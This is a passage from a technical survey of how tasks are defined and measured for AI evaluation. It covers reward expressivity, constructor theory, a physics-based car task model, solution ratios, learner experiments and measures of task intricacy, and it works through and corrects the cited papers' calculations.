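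Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these three accounts, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A household version of one of their examples shows why. A robot alternates between two sinks and should wash at one and rinse at the other, but it doesn't matter which is which. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the rewards for washing at each sink, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the rewards for rinsing. The acceptable policies earn *w*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₁ + *w*₂ per round. Washing at both sinks earns *w*₁ + *w*₂, and rinsing at both earns *r*₁ + *r*₂. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting changes how much each sink counts, but the totals remain equal.

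Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition. In nearly every condition, some sets fitted no reward function. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

One remedy is to describe the state in more detail. If the robot's state included what it did at the previous sink, a reward for doing something different would convey the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) cites a demonstration that a simple way of constructing states resolves one of the 2021 counterexamples. But then whether a reward can express a task depends on how finely the designer has described the world.

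Conversely, different rewards can express the same task. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the preferences unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares such rewards to an active sentence and its passive version, which differ in form but have the same meaning. The paper treats the reward as the goal's form and the preferences the reward expresses as the goal's meaning.

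They also show why combining behaviours is a risky way to build new tasks. Suppose a rat has one good route to a big cheese that passes a small blue one, and another that passes a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. This favours definitions based on goals if a task theory is to construct tasks out of parts.

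Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, wanted a definition that would also cover tests of animals and people. The agent and environment can exchange signals at any moment, without taking turns, and rewards are optional. A task μ involves chance, so each trial can present a different instance. Each policy π has an expected response *R*(π, μ) between 0 and 1. The evaluator sets a tolerance ε, and the acceptable policies are

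{π : *R*(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε}.

One example is a task that trainers gave to a dolphin called Talon. The subject sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. Many studies count 80% correct as success. Hernández-Orallo describes programs that do this task without counting the dots. They pick random points on each panel and compare how many land on a dot. The program was right 86.75% of the time with 100 points per panel, 84.95% with 50, and 74.6% with 10. At an error tolerance of 0.2, the 100-point and 50-point programs are both acceptable, but at 0.15 only the 100-point program is. The task also needs many instances. If the same two panels appeared every time, a subject could succeed by always choosing the same side.

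### Possible and impossible tasks

In physics, *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) proposes expressing the laws of physics as statements about which transformations can be caused and which cannot. In this theory, a task is a set of pairs, each linking a permitted input state of a physical system to a permitted output state. To perform the task {*p* → *q*, *q* → *r*, *q* → *s*}, a device must turn *p* into *q*, may turn *q* into either *r* or *s*, and may do anything with other inputs. A *constructor* is anything that can cause such a transformation and remain able to do it again, as catalysts and factories approximately do. A task is *possible* if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and repeatably a constructor could perform it, and *impossible* otherwise.

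Deutsch leaves the constructor out of the task, much as the Reykjavik group leaves out the controller. Most laws of chemistry hold whatever the catalyst is, and Deutsch expects the basic laws of physics to be similarly independent of the constructor. The description of a task includes energy sources and waste products, and it refers only to intrinsic properties of the things transformed. So no construction task can be about the Eiffel Tower in particular, such as making miniature copies out of its metal. The task has to start from any structure that matches the tower's specification, and it must list the energy source and the waste as well as the miniatures.

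Deutsch and Marletto (2025) explain in *Constructor theory of time* that a task does not specify what happens while it is performed or how long it takes. Belenchia considers this unacceptable for an AI theory of physical tasks. One could presumably impose a one-hour limit by including a clock among the inputs and requiring it to show less than an hour at the end.

Deutsch also conjectures that any network of possible tasks, with the outputs of each as inputs to the next, is itself possible. This would be a useful law for anyone who builds large tasks from small ones. The converse is false because a possible task can have impossible parts, such as one that creates energy and another that destroys the same amount. An evaluator who finds that a subtask is impossible on its own therefore cannot conclude that the whole task is impossible.

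### The same cases under each definition

Three cases can test whether these definitions agree about when two tasks are the same. Belenchia discusses washing dishes at home and in weightlessness, and a logic circuit described by its gates or by the chemical reactions in its components. The third case is an exam question worded in two ways.

| Definition | Dishes at home and in weightlessness | Circuit as gates and as chemistry | Question in two wordings |
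|---|---|---|---|
| Problem assigned to an agent (2016) | Can be the same task in two task-environments | Different, as the variables differ | Different |
| Belenchia's eight components | Different | Different | Different |
| Mapping with a loss | Poor fit | Same if the inputs and outputs are encoded alike | Same task, two inputs |
| Reward function | Can be the same | Different, as the states differ | Can be the same |
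| Set of acceptable policies | Different | Different, as the states differ | Can be the same |
| Hernández-Orallo's stochastic task | Two tasks, or two instances of one | Depends on the signals exchanged | Two tasks, or two instances of one |
| Deutsch's transformation | Same, unless gravity counts as an input | Same if both descriptions pick out the same physical states | Can be one task with two inputs |
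| Query, environment and check | Different | Different, as the environments differ | Different |

In the dishes example, a result by Abel and colleagues supports including the environment in the task. They prove that sometimes each of several environments has a reward function that expresses the task, but no single reward function expresses it in all of them, so the designer needs to know where the agent will work. In constructor theory, Deutsch and Marletto similarly distinguish between a separate constructor for each kind of input and one constructor that handles every kind without a separate indication of which it has received. The single constructor is harder to achieve, and for some tasks in quantum physics it is impossible even though the separate ones are possible. By the same reasoning, a robot that can wash up anywhere has a more demanding task than two specialised robots, one for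 kitchens and one for space stations.

Constructor theory handles the circuit most neatly. Its inputs and outputs are *attributes*, which *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) defines as sets of states that share a property. "Output on" can therefore stand for the set of all chemical states in which the output voltage is high, so the two descriptions of the circuit refer to the same set. Smaller sets make a task more detailed. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) illustrates this with a die. A device for the task {even → odd} must turn any even face into an odd one, whereas a device for {6 → odd} only has to do this for a six. Someone still has to choose the sets, but the choice is explicit.

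Under a strict reading of the 2016 definition, adding even a comma to the exam question creates a new task, because the task includes how someone communicates it. In machine learning, the two wordings are two inputs with the same correct output. An evaluator who wants to study the effect of wording has to draw on both definitions, treating the question as the same throughout and its wording as a separate component that can be changed.

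None of the definitions applies to "help me with my business" as it stands. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that people typically describe tasks informally, so a system's designer must determine what counts as a solution. *CraftBench-UE* avoids such requests by accepting only outcomes specific enough to verify with explicit checks. *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding a suitable agent, replaces each high-level goal with a set of concrete queries and judges agents on the whole set. For the business, the queries might include drafting an invoice, finding a cheaper supplier and forecasting next month's cash. Another evaluator could choose different queries, and an agent might do well on one set and badly on the other.

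Open requests pose a further problem for rewards. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can encode a goal only if every pair of options can be compared. Suppose an owner wants both higher profits and free evenings but cannot say how much of one is worth how much of the other. No reward function captures that purpose, so the designer would have to make up the relative values.

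### Who decides when two tasks are the same

Whatever list of components defines a task, evaluators need a rule about which differences to ignore when deciding whether two tasks are the same. Requiring every component to match is too strict, because the same errand on Monday and on Tuesday would count as two different tasks just because the start times differ.

Alam (2026), in *Trace*, gives an unusually explicit one. *Trace* generates visual puzzles for training AI models, such as questions about charts and diagrams. A task consists of a *scene grammar* (the kinds of objects, relations and layouts that can appear), a program that computes the answer, an answer type and a scoring rule. Two tasks count as one only if all four are equivalent. In practice:

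- A new colour scheme changes only the rendering.
- A new number of objects makes a new instance of the same task.
- Asking for the smallest value instead of the largest is a variant of the same task.
- Counting objects that are red *or* square, instead of red *and* square, is a new task.

By this rule *Trace* has 1,000 tasks. It has 1,475 query variants, so a stricter rule would have produced a much longer list. Alam draws the line here because the system samples tasks equally often during training, and splitting one task into several would give its computation too much weight. Someone with a different purpose could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The rule also depends on how the author computes the answer. Finding an angle directly and finding it through algebra are separate tasks in *Trace*, although an AI model may solve both in some third way.

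Other papers decide what counts as a task less formally. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which jobs AI could take over, uses the multi-step tasks in an occupational database, such as compiling lists that describe a company's products. It chose these over low-level activities such as "translate information" because they reflect actual job responsibilities. *AutoTailor* (2026), a system that adapts agents to websites, uses a written prompt to assess whether a series of actions corresponds to "a single, meaningful, self-contained user task".

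Belenchia tries to settle the matter with four principles:

1. The environment, including the controller's body, is part of the task.
2. The level of detail is part of the task.
3. The controller's sensors and actuators set the limits of relevant detail.
4. Variables that do not constrain the solution space do not affect the task.

The second principle leaves most of the problem unsolved. It treats the circuit described by gates and the same circuit described by chemistry as two tasks, even if flicking one switch completes both. It therefore distinguishes between descriptions, which the designer writes. Belenchia accepts this and makes the designer responsible for ensuring that the description reasonably matches the real world.

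The third principle partly answers this. People cannot see or move single atoms, so an atom-by-atom account of washing-up is more detailed than a human washer could use. An evaluator could work out a robot's limit from the specifications of its cameras and grippers. However, this sets only the finest useful level, and the designer can still choose a coarser one. Belenchia even allows "open door" to be a single action if the controller already knows how to do it. This seems to make the task depend on the controller, but Belenchia answers that one can always rewrite it as commands to the actuators. The principle helps less with language models. If the body is a channel for text, the finest level is the individual character, so every rewording counts as a new task at that level.

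The fourth principle comes closest to a test of whether two tasks are the same, because it identifies a kind of difference to ignore. In Belenchia's example, a lamp lights when three switches are in the right combination, one of eight possible combinations. The designer then adds 997 switches that have no connection to the lamp. Under the principle, this is still the same task, with good reason, since one-eighth of all possible settings still light the lamp. Someone who does not know which switches matter may need far more effort, but Belenchia counts that as difficulty for a particular performer. The principle's weakness is that the designer has to know the solution space, which is easy for the lamp but impossible for a task like helping a business, because nobody can list all the ways to do it.

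So an evaluator following the principles must choose a level of detail and state it, but the principles do not determine which level is right. Stating the choice may be enough for many purposes. The Reynolds number also involves a choice, since *L* could be the chord of a wing or its span, and engineers avoid confusion by agreeing to use the chord. Evaluators could likewise agree on a level of detail for one family of tasks. To compare tasks from families whose designers chose different levels, they would still need a way to translate between those levels, which the principles do not provide.

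### Which definitions leave room for parameters

A definition is useful to testers if its components meet the first two of the five conditions, because testers can then measure the components in advance and change them one at a time.

Belenchia's eight components give a tester the most to vary. At least for a physical task, a tester can move a deadline, tighten a constraint, widen a goal's error bounds or make the body's sensors noisier. Hernández-Orallo's definition adds the tolerance, the number of trials and the mix of instances to the list. The machine-learning definition allows a tester to change which inputs occur and how often, but does not include time or energy.

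Abel and colleagues varied six quantities in their experiments, including the number of states and actions, the randomness of the environment and the number of acceptable policies. All six are measurable in advance. But the experiments measured how often a suitable reward function exists, not how well an agent performs.

Constructor theory can accommodate physical quantities precisely. Belenchia cites Deutsch's example of turning a mass of hydrogen into a given mass of gold with a limited supply of energy. For each mass of hydrogen, the task is impossible below a minimum amount of energy. An evaluator could use such a boundary to identify tests that no system could pass. It would not help to rank GSM8K's problems, which are all possible, since schoolchildren can solve them.

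The query, environment and check of an agent benchmark do not include a quantity, but evaluators can often find one in a particular benchmark. The tasks in *CoworkerBench* have between 2 and 14 active coworkers and between 1 and 19 checks, which anyone can count beforehand. Changing only one of these numbers is probably harder, because a new coworker may need new messages and checks. In Yin and Feng's simulated coding tasks, the designers know which sequence of actions reliably passes the check with the least resource use, so they can calculate this minimum for each task before any agent attempts it. The minimum depends on the weights they choose for time, text, tool calls and files.

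*CraftBench-UE* has a simple way to change one component at a time. When a game behaviour suits both C++ and Blueprint, Unreal's visual programming language, *CraftBench-UE* can turn it into a pair of tasks that differ only in the form in which the agent must deliver it. A difference between an agent's scores on the two versions is easier to interpret than a difference between its scores on two unrelated tasks, although programming language is not a quantity like wind speed.

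## A task model built from physics

An evaluator who wants to vary one component of a task with predictable results needs to know how that component affects the rest. Mechanics already supplies much of this knowledge for physical tasks. In the second half of the 2016 paper, Thórisson and colleagues use it to model a task as a small simulated world with a goal, so that an evaluator can calculate what is possible in that world before placing any AI system in it. They offer this sketch as one possible form of task theory, and only for physical tasks.

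### Worlds, states and bodies

The model starts with a world,

*W* = ⟨*V*, *F*, *S*₀, *D*, *R*⟩.

*V* is the set of variables. *F* is the dynamics, the rules that turn the state of the world at one moment into its state a moment later. *S*₀ is the initial state, and *D* gives each variable a domain, the values it can take. *R* is a possibly empty set of relations that hold in every state.

The paper's example is a car on a frictionless surface. It has six variables, which start at time 0, energy 10, position 2, velocity 0, power 0 and mass 2. (The units can be seconds, joules, metres, watts and kilograms.) In each short step of length δ:

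- time rises by δ;
- energy falls by δ × power;
- position rises by δ × velocity;
- velocity becomes √(velocity² + 2δ × power/mass).

The last rule expresses the conservation of energy, since the fuel burned in a step becomes kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The controller sets the power from outside, so the paper states the power's domain explicitly, as 0 to 10 watts. The paper lists no relations for *R*, but the rules imply that the fuel left plus the kinetic energy always equals 10 joules. A designer could add this relation to catch errors in the simulation.

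An environment consists of some of a world's variables and the rules that concern them. A *state* gives a value to every variable. A *partial state* gives a lower and an upper bound to only some of the variables, so it stands for a set of states. For example, "position between 9.9 and 10.1" is a partial state that doesn't restrict the car's speed. Goals and failures are normally partial states, because sensors are imprecise and most variables don't matter to any given task.

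The agent's body is a pair of lists,

*B* = ⟨*V*_S, *V*_A⟩,

where *V*_S contains the variables that the controller can read and *V*_A those that it can set. The car's body is ⟨{position}, {power}⟩. Its controller therefore has no speedometer, fuel gauge or clock, although the goal involves both fuel and time. Adding velocity to the first list would give the controller more information without changing what the car can physically do.

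In 2015, Thórisson and colleagues defined a task as either bringing about a goal state or maintaining one. The 2016 model instead treats both as one kind of task, with different durations. For example, a task might require staying beyond 10 metres for a tenth of a second, which people would usually call reaching a place, or for an hour, which they would call staying there.

### A car with ten joules

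The goal is to get beyond position 10 in less than 5 seconds with some energy left, so the car has 8 metres to cover. At a constant power *P*, the engine delivers *Pt* joules in *t* seconds. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy gives a speed of √(2*Pt*/*m*), and adding up the speed over time gives the distance:

*d* = ⅔ √(2*Pt*³/*m*).

The paper mentions two ways to drive the car. At full power, the tank is empty after 1 second. By then the car has covered 2.11 metres and is moving at 3.16 metres per second, so it coasts the remaining 5.89 metres in 1.863 seconds and arrives after 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 watts, the trip takes 9.865 seconds and leaves 8.52 joules in the tank. Both of the paper's results are correct in continuous time, but neither run meets the goal as stated, because the first ends with an empty tank and the second finishes almost 5 seconds late.

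The full-power result also depends on a rule that the printed dynamics omit. They keep the position from falling below zero but not the energy, so the car could stay at full power all the way and arrive after 2.433 seconds with −14.3 joules of energy. These slips are easy to fix, and the model is explicit enough that a reader can find them with a calculator.

Other runs do meet the goal. Solving the equation for power gives

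*P* = 9*md*²/(8*t*³),

which is 1.152 watts for a 5-second trip. That uses 5.76 joules, and a car with slightly more power than this arrives just in time with over 4 joules left. A better plan is to use full power at the start and then coast. If the burn lasts *s* seconds, the distance covered after 5 seconds is

√(10*s*) × (5 − *s*/3).

This equals 8 metres when *s* is about 0.265, so the car needs about 2.65 joules. No other plan uses less energy with this engine, because the car never slows down and burning fuel earlier makes the car faster for more of the trip. Even an engine of unlimited power would need 2.56 joules, the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram car at 1.6 metres per second.

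With the same equations, an evaluator can work out what happens when the mass or the deadline changes:

| Mass and deadline | Energy needed at constant power | Energy needed with full power, then coasting | Possible with 10 joules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, 5 s (original) | 5.76 J | 2.65 J | Yes, either way |
| 4 kg, 5 s | 11.52 J | 5.52 J | Only with coasting |
| 2 kg, 4 s | 9.00 J | 4.30 J | Yes, either way |
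| 2 kg, 3.3 s | 13.22 J | 6.77 J | Only with coasting |
| 2 kg, 2.5 s | 23.04 J | 17.30 J | No |

At constant power, doubling the mass doubles the energy needed, and halving the deadline quadruples it. Constant power fails for deadlines below about 3.79 seconds, and coasting fails below 2.86. So a controller that succeeds with a deadline of 4 seconds but fails at 3.3 is likely spreading its fuel too evenly. If it fails at 2.5 seconds, the evaluator learns nothing about it, because every controller would fail.

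A designer can also use the model to identify impossible variants of the task. Thórisson and colleagues suggest extending the task so that the car must stop at the end or drive back to the start. Under their rules the velocity can never fall, so no controller could do either unless the designer added friction, a brake or a reverse gear.

This is close to what the aircraft engineer has. Mass and deadline are easy to measure in advance and to set separately, so they satisfy the first two of the five conditions. They only partly satisfy the third, a known relation to performance, because the equations give the least energy that any controller needs, but not how much a particular controller will use or how often it will miss the deadline.

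### The share of action sequences that succeed

Thórisson and colleagues wanted a more general measure of how easy a task is to fail. They propose mapping all possible sequences of actions and finding what share of them solve the task. This ratio is the probability that a performer acting at random would succeed. An evaluator could calculate it separately for limits on time, energy and other resources, and so place every task in a multidimensional space. Thórisson and colleagues expect distances in this space to represent real physical measurements. But a difference of one second and a difference of one joule can't be combined into a single distance unless someone decides how many joules to treat as equal to a second.

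The car shows how the ratio works. Suppose a random performer picks one power level and keeps it. Levels between 1.152 and 2.635 watts succeed. Below that range the car is late, and above it the tank runs dry before the line. If all levels from 0 to 10 watts are equally likely, the ratio is 14.8%. Now suppose that the pedal has fixed settings:

- With settings 5 watts apart, none of the 3 works.
- With settings 2.5 watts apart, 1 of 5 works (20%).
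- With settings 1 watt apart, 1 of 11 works (9%).
- With settings half a watt apart, 3 of 21 work (14%).

The car, fuel and target are the same in every case. Finer power settings bring the ratio closer to 14.8%, but dividing time more finely does not. If the performer picks a new random level many times a second, its choices average out at about 5 watts, and the tank is empty after about 2 seconds, with the car nearly 4 metres short of the line. The ratio therefore approaches zero as the choices become more frequent. A real motor accepts commands only at a certain rate and in certain steps, so a defender could reply that the ratio is well defined for any one body. But a faster motor controller could then make the same errand look almost impossible, although a competent driver would find it no harder.

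Mapping every sequence is feasible only for very small tasks, so the group proposes calculating ratios for small tasks and combining them. The paper's example is that "serial composition multiplies the ratios". This is right for two separate combination locks. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of opening at random, the chance of opening both is 1 in 100. Multiplying the ratios fails when the first subtask changes the conditions of the second.

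Shared fuel is the simplest case. Suppose a trip has two legs, a driver burns 1, 2 or 3 units of fuel on each, and a leg succeeds if the driver burns at least 2. If each leg has its own tank of 3 units, the fraction of choices that work is 2/3 for each leg and 4/9 for the trip. If both legs share a tank of 4 units, only one of the nine possible plans works, which is to burn 2 units on each leg. The fraction for the trip is then 1/9, a quarter of the 4/9 found by multiplying the fractions for the two legs.

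The error can also go the other way. A second leg of 8 metres, to be covered in another 5 seconds, would be hard for the frictionless car from a standing start. But any run that succeeds on the first leg averages more than 1.6 metres per second, and the car never slows down, so it will complete the second leg with the engine off.

The correct rule multiplies the first subtask's ratio by the second's ratio when the second starts from the states in which successful runs of the first end. Applying it requires tracking those end states, which is much of the work the shortcut was supposed to save. The problem is especially awkward for this theory because Thórisson and colleagues hold that every realistic task should have a deadline and an energy budget, and the parts of a larger task usually share both.

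### Software for building tasks

The group's prototype, FraMoTEC, implements the model in Python with six kinds of building block. *Objects* have a position, velocity, mass and friction. *Transitions* are extra rules, such as one that makes a car lighter as it burns fuel. *Motors* and *sensors* form the body, and a designer can make a sensor noisy or coarse. *Systems* contain other blocks, so a designer can replace one kind of car with another without changing the rest. *Goals* have a target value, a tolerance and time limits, and one goal can require that another be met first. For example, requiring the car to also be standing still at the end turns a race into a parking task.

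For any task, FraMoTEC can draw a curve of the least energy needed for each finishing time. The curve for the 2016 car would pass through 6.77 joules at 3.3 seconds, 4.30 at 4 seconds and 2.65 at 5 seconds. An evaluator can plot a controller's attempts on the same graph and see how much energy each attempt wasted.

Thorarensen and colleagues tried the task model with SARSA, a simple reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The first task was a one-dimensional race. The learner had to use a 200-watt motor to move an object to within 5 units of a target, taking no more than 60 seconds and using no more than 5,000 joules. Every quarter of a second it chose full power forwards, full power backwards or no power. The researchers had removed the half-power settings because they held the learner back. It practised on shorter distances that gradually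 increased, then made 200 attempts at the full task, still learning as it went. The second task added a plotter that the learner had to switch on at the right place. While the plotter was on, the object could not move.

On the plotter task they also tested a hand-written controller, which drove at full power towards the target and switched on the plotter once it was close. It did much better than the learner and was more consistent, but it did not improve with practice. A single score would not have shown that difference. The comparison between the two tasks is less informative because the plotter version has an extra object, an extra motor, a locking rule, a second goal and twice the energy limit, so no one can tell which change caused a difference in results. One reason for wanting a task theory was to avoid this problem.

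A third experiment came closer to varying only one thing, the number of objects. Tasks had either 10 or 20 objects, and each object started at around 3 and had to end within 0.5 of 10. A simple controller always pushed the object furthest from its target. Over 100 attempts at each size, the 20-object task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues infer that the controller scales well, though they allow that the result may partly reflect how the environment is built. To separate these explanations, they would need to know how the minimum time and energy grow with the number of objects. They describe this kind of prediction as a major piece of future work, which means the software could build task variants whose effects the theory could not yet predict.

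*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) ran a more careful test in SAGE, a later simulator from the group, to study what happens when a familiar task suddenly changes. The task is to balance a pole half a metre long, weighing 0.1 kilograms, on a 1-kilogram cart. Every fiftieth of a second, the learner pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A learner has mastered the task when 100 attempts in a row last an average of 195 steps, or 3.9 seconds.

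Once a learner had done this, the researchers swapped the controls, so that the command for "left" pushed the cart right. After the learner mastered the new version, they swapped the controls back. They tested four reinforcement learners and OpenNARS for Applications, a reasoning system intended as a step towards general intelligence. Most learners had 30 independent runs, but one reinforcement learner, an actor-critic, had 10, and OpenNARS, which behaves deterministically, had 5.

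All five did much worse when the controls changed. Only OpenNARS did about as well after the final swap as it had at the beginning. The paper is inconsistent about the others. According to its abstract, retraining was long and most never regained their first level while the controls were swapped. But according to its discussion, the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network met the success condition faster after every change. In a separate test, the actor-critic spent 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 attempts with swapped controls. The longer it spent, the worse it did when the normal controls returned. Eberding and colleagues suggest that it had to unlearn one habit before it could acquire the other.

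Swapping the controls leaves every physical quantity in the task unchanged, including the masses, forces and time limits. Any sequence of pushes that balances the pole with normal controls also balances it with swapped controls once left and right are exchanged, so the solution ratio is the same too. The swapped version is hard because of the learner's past training, which a theory of tasks without controllers leaves out. The experiment therefore supports both the group's call for controlled variation and its admission that evaluators would also need a theory of learning.

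The five learners also did not face quite the same task by the group's own definition, which counts the body as part of the task-environment. Three received continuous sensor readings. The researchers sorted the readings into 2,592 combinations for the Q-learner and 256 for OpenNARS, because neither could handle continuous values. OpenNARS also had a third action, not pushing at all. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these categories gives a learner some of the designers' knowledge, and that this may help explain the Q-learner's good results.

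### Text, code and law

Thorarensen and colleagues mention three kinds of task: classifying images, grouping data points, and controlling a body to change an environment over time. They focus mainly on the last, but hope eventually to cover all real-world tasks with limited resources. People now use AI largely to produce text and code, so it matters a great deal whether the approach can be extended to those uses.

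The notation can also describe writing tasks. A document could be a world with one variable per character, and the commands of a text editor could be its dynamics. But physical quantities no longer indicate success. Leaving "not" out of the lease clause "The tenant may not sublet the flat" barely changes the time and energy needed to type it, but reverses its legal effect. Error bounds stop working too. A car at 9.9 metres has nearly reached 10, but a clause that is one word off may be worthless, and one with entirely different words may be just as good as the original. Whether a clause succeeds can also depend on how a judge reads it, and nobody can write down the dynamics of that.

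Code is an easier case because the definition of a programming language supplies exact rules and automatic tests can define the goal. Physical limits sometimes matter too, for instance when a program has to finish within a second on a given computer. However, the solution ratio doesn't distinguish easy programming tasks from hard ones. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible strings of 100 printable characters, and hardly any of them would pass the tests for a given problem, so a random performer would fail at easy and hard tasks alike.

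Evaluators can also check the outcome of tasks on websites. AI Engineer's guide to simulated environments for reinforcement learning gives the example of WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites on which agents carry out tasks. The guide warns that a shared interface does not make such environments equivalent, because each defines its own available information, effects of actions and conditions for success. Common units are probably the biggest loss in moving from physical to symbolic tasks. Joules and seconds mean the same for a car as for a crane, but an evaluator who counts the forms on one website and the failing tests in one program has no way to convert one count into the other.

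Writing a contract also takes time and energy, as the group could reply, and an evaluator can set a deadline for it. But most of the effort happens inside the controller, as with the word problems in GSM8K, and a bad contract can take as long to write as a good one. Mechanics gives 2.863 seconds as the car's fastest possible time, whereas no comparable calculation gives the shortest time in which someone could draft a sound lease.

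The approach therefore suits robots and vehicles best, since their physical limits often decide whether a task is possible. The group's later work gave more weight to cause and effect. Belenchia's 2021 thesis, for example, tries to ground tasks in causal relations. Causal relations need no common physical unit, so they can also describe a software task, as in "changing this line makes that test fail". The thesis, however, is about systems that act in the physical world. The group did not pursue task theory for much longer, at least under that name. Thórisson's list of selected publications runs to 2024, but its last titles on task theory date from 2021.

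## Task complexity and difficulty for a performer

Someone who knows the code to a bicycle lock with three number wheels can open it in a few seconds, while someone who doesn't may need up to 1,000 attempts. The lock is equally complicated in both cases. The Reykjavik group therefore distinguishes between *intricacy*, which is how complicated a task is in itself, and *difficulty*, which is how hard it is for a particular performer. Evaluators could measure intricacy before running any AI system, so it would be useful if it predicted something about performance. The group defines intricacy using diagrams of cause and effect.

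### Causal diagrams of tasks

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the modern form, lets an analyst imagine setting any variable to any value. Real agents can set only a few things directly, so Belenchia marks three special kinds of variable:

- *Manipulable* variables are the commands that the controller can send, such as "push left". No arrows lead into them, because only the controller sets them and it is not part of the task.
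- *Observable* variables are sensor readings. Arrows lead into them from whatever the sensor measures and from anything that disturbs it, such as poor light.
- *Goal* variables must reach or stay within a certain range. A task can also have negative goal variables, for which reaching the range means failure.

In the cart-and-pole task from the group's experiments, the only manipulable variable is the push to the left or right. The four observables are the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The goals concern the true position and angle, which the diagram keeps separate from the sensors' readings.

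Belenchia uses the lock to show how a diagram can determine how to divide a task. If the performer knows the code, one could divide the task into setting three separate digits, or into setting the first two together and then the third. Belenchia divides the task according to the lock's mechanisms. Each wheel turns independently, so there are three subgoals, which can be completed in any order. If another lock had a single wheel numbered from 00 to 99 that set the first two digits at once, there would be only two subgoals, even though the lock would accept the same codes.

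The rule works well for the lock because turning one wheel does not move the others. Pushing the cart, however, also tips the pole. The diagram still shows two subgoals, staying near the centre and keeping the pole upright, but no controller can pursue them one at a time.

A designer can also join two diagrams by merging the variables they share. If two legs of a trip share a fuel tank, the joined diagram has one fuel variable connected to both, which shows that the designer should not multiply the legs' success ratios. The designer still has to calculate the correct ratio.

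### Four measures of intricacy

Belenchia proposes four ways to measure intricacy, in order of preference:

1. *Model count* is the smallest number of cause-and-effect models that cover all the relations on a path to a goal. A system can use each model forwards, to predict, or backwards, to plan.
2. *Causal chains* are counted by number, length and type. For the type, Belenchia suggests a quantity from learning theory, the VC dimension, which reflects how flexible a kind of function is. It is 1 for a simple threshold and *d* + 1 for a linear function of *d* variables.
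3. *Smallest solution* is the size of the smallest tree of commands that completes the task.
4. *Success share* is the solution ratio from the 2016 paper.

Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2021), in *About the Intricacy of Tasks*, keep the model count and the causal chains and combine them in a single measure. They add a third part, the number of hidden confounders, variables that influence the path to the goal but that the agent cannot observe.

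The paper's examples all involve moving to a target position. On an open grid, the task needs only two models. Adding visible walls raises the number to four. Making those walls invisible keeps it at four but adds two hidden confounders. In a continuous space where the agent has to turn and drive, the task needs five models and has no confounders. The paper ranks this task as the most intricate because it gives the number of models the most weight. It does not specify how many confounders would outweigh one extra model, and a learner might well find invisible walls harder than steering.

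### The lamp and its idle switches

Adding 997 idle switches to Belenchia's three-switch lamp leaves its intricacy unchanged, since every relation that matters is the same as before. How much harder the lamp becomes to light depends on how the performer searches:

- A performer that sets every switch at random succeeds one time in eight, whether there are 3 switches or 1,000.
- A performer that can see the wires tries only the three that matter, and needs at most eight attempts.
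- A performer that counts through the settings in order, as a car's mileage counter runs through numbers, also needs at most eight attempts when there are 3 switches. With 1,000, it still needs no more than eight if the three that matter are the ones that change fastest. If they are the ones that change slowest, it must go through 2⁹⁹⁷ settings of the idle switches before any of the three moves. In the worst case it needs about 9 × 10³⁰⁰ attempts.

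Belenchia writes that the larger version takes additional effort because a controller must now find out which switches matter. But the random performer can light the lamp without learning this. To identify those switches, it can wait until the lamp is on, then flip each switch in turn, resetting it before trying the next. Only the three that matter will turn the lamp off, and testing every switch takes at most 1,000 tests. Belenchia attributes differences between performers mainly to their familiarity with the task, but here two performers equally unfamiliar with it differ by a factor of more than 10²⁹⁹ because of their search methods.

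The example supports the group's decision to separate intricacy from difficulty. It also shows that intricacy alone can be a very poor predictor of how long a performer will take.

### Does the complexity belong to the task or to its description?

If the four measures all captured the same property, they should rise and fall together. They often do not:

| Change | Model count | Causal chains | Smallest solution | Success share |
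|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 997 idle switches to the lamp | Same | Same | Same | Same or far lower, depending on the actions |
| Make a maze ten times larger | Same | Same | Larger | Lower |
| Start next to the goal | Same | Same | Smaller | Higher |
| Write the cart's physics in fewer equations | Lower | Shorter | Same | Same |

The top right entry depends on what counts as an action. If one action sets all the switches, one action in eight succeeds, however many idle switches there are. Suppose instead that each action flips one switch, and that the three that matter all start in the wrong position. With 3 switches, 6 of the 27 sequences of three flips light the lamp, but with 1,000 switches, 6 in a billion do. Measured this way, the success share violates Belenchia's own principle that irrelevant variables do not affect a task.

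Belenchia also states that intricacy does not depend on the starting conditions. This is false when the measure is the smallest solution. Belenchia acknowledges this when introducing that measure and suggests reporting the best, average and worst cases instead.

The model count has a different problem, which is that it depends on how the equations are written. The thesis describes the cart and pole with six equations, two of them for accelerations. Substituting these two into the equations for speed leaves four. All the quantities could even be put in a list and described by a single equation, so the minimum count is one unless the modelling language limits what a model may contain. Belenchia suggests that AERA, a learning system developed by the group, could generate the models automatically. That might make the counts reproducible, but they would still depend on AERA's modelling language.

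Belenchia accepts that a more detailed description of a task includes more causal relations and therefore gives a higher intricacy. This is consistent with treating the level of detail as part of the task, but evaluators can then compare the intricacy of two tasks only after describing both at the same level of detail. According to a note in *About the Intricacy of Tasks*, the group has not yet worked out how an agent's own representation of a task changes the level of detail, and therefore the intricacy.

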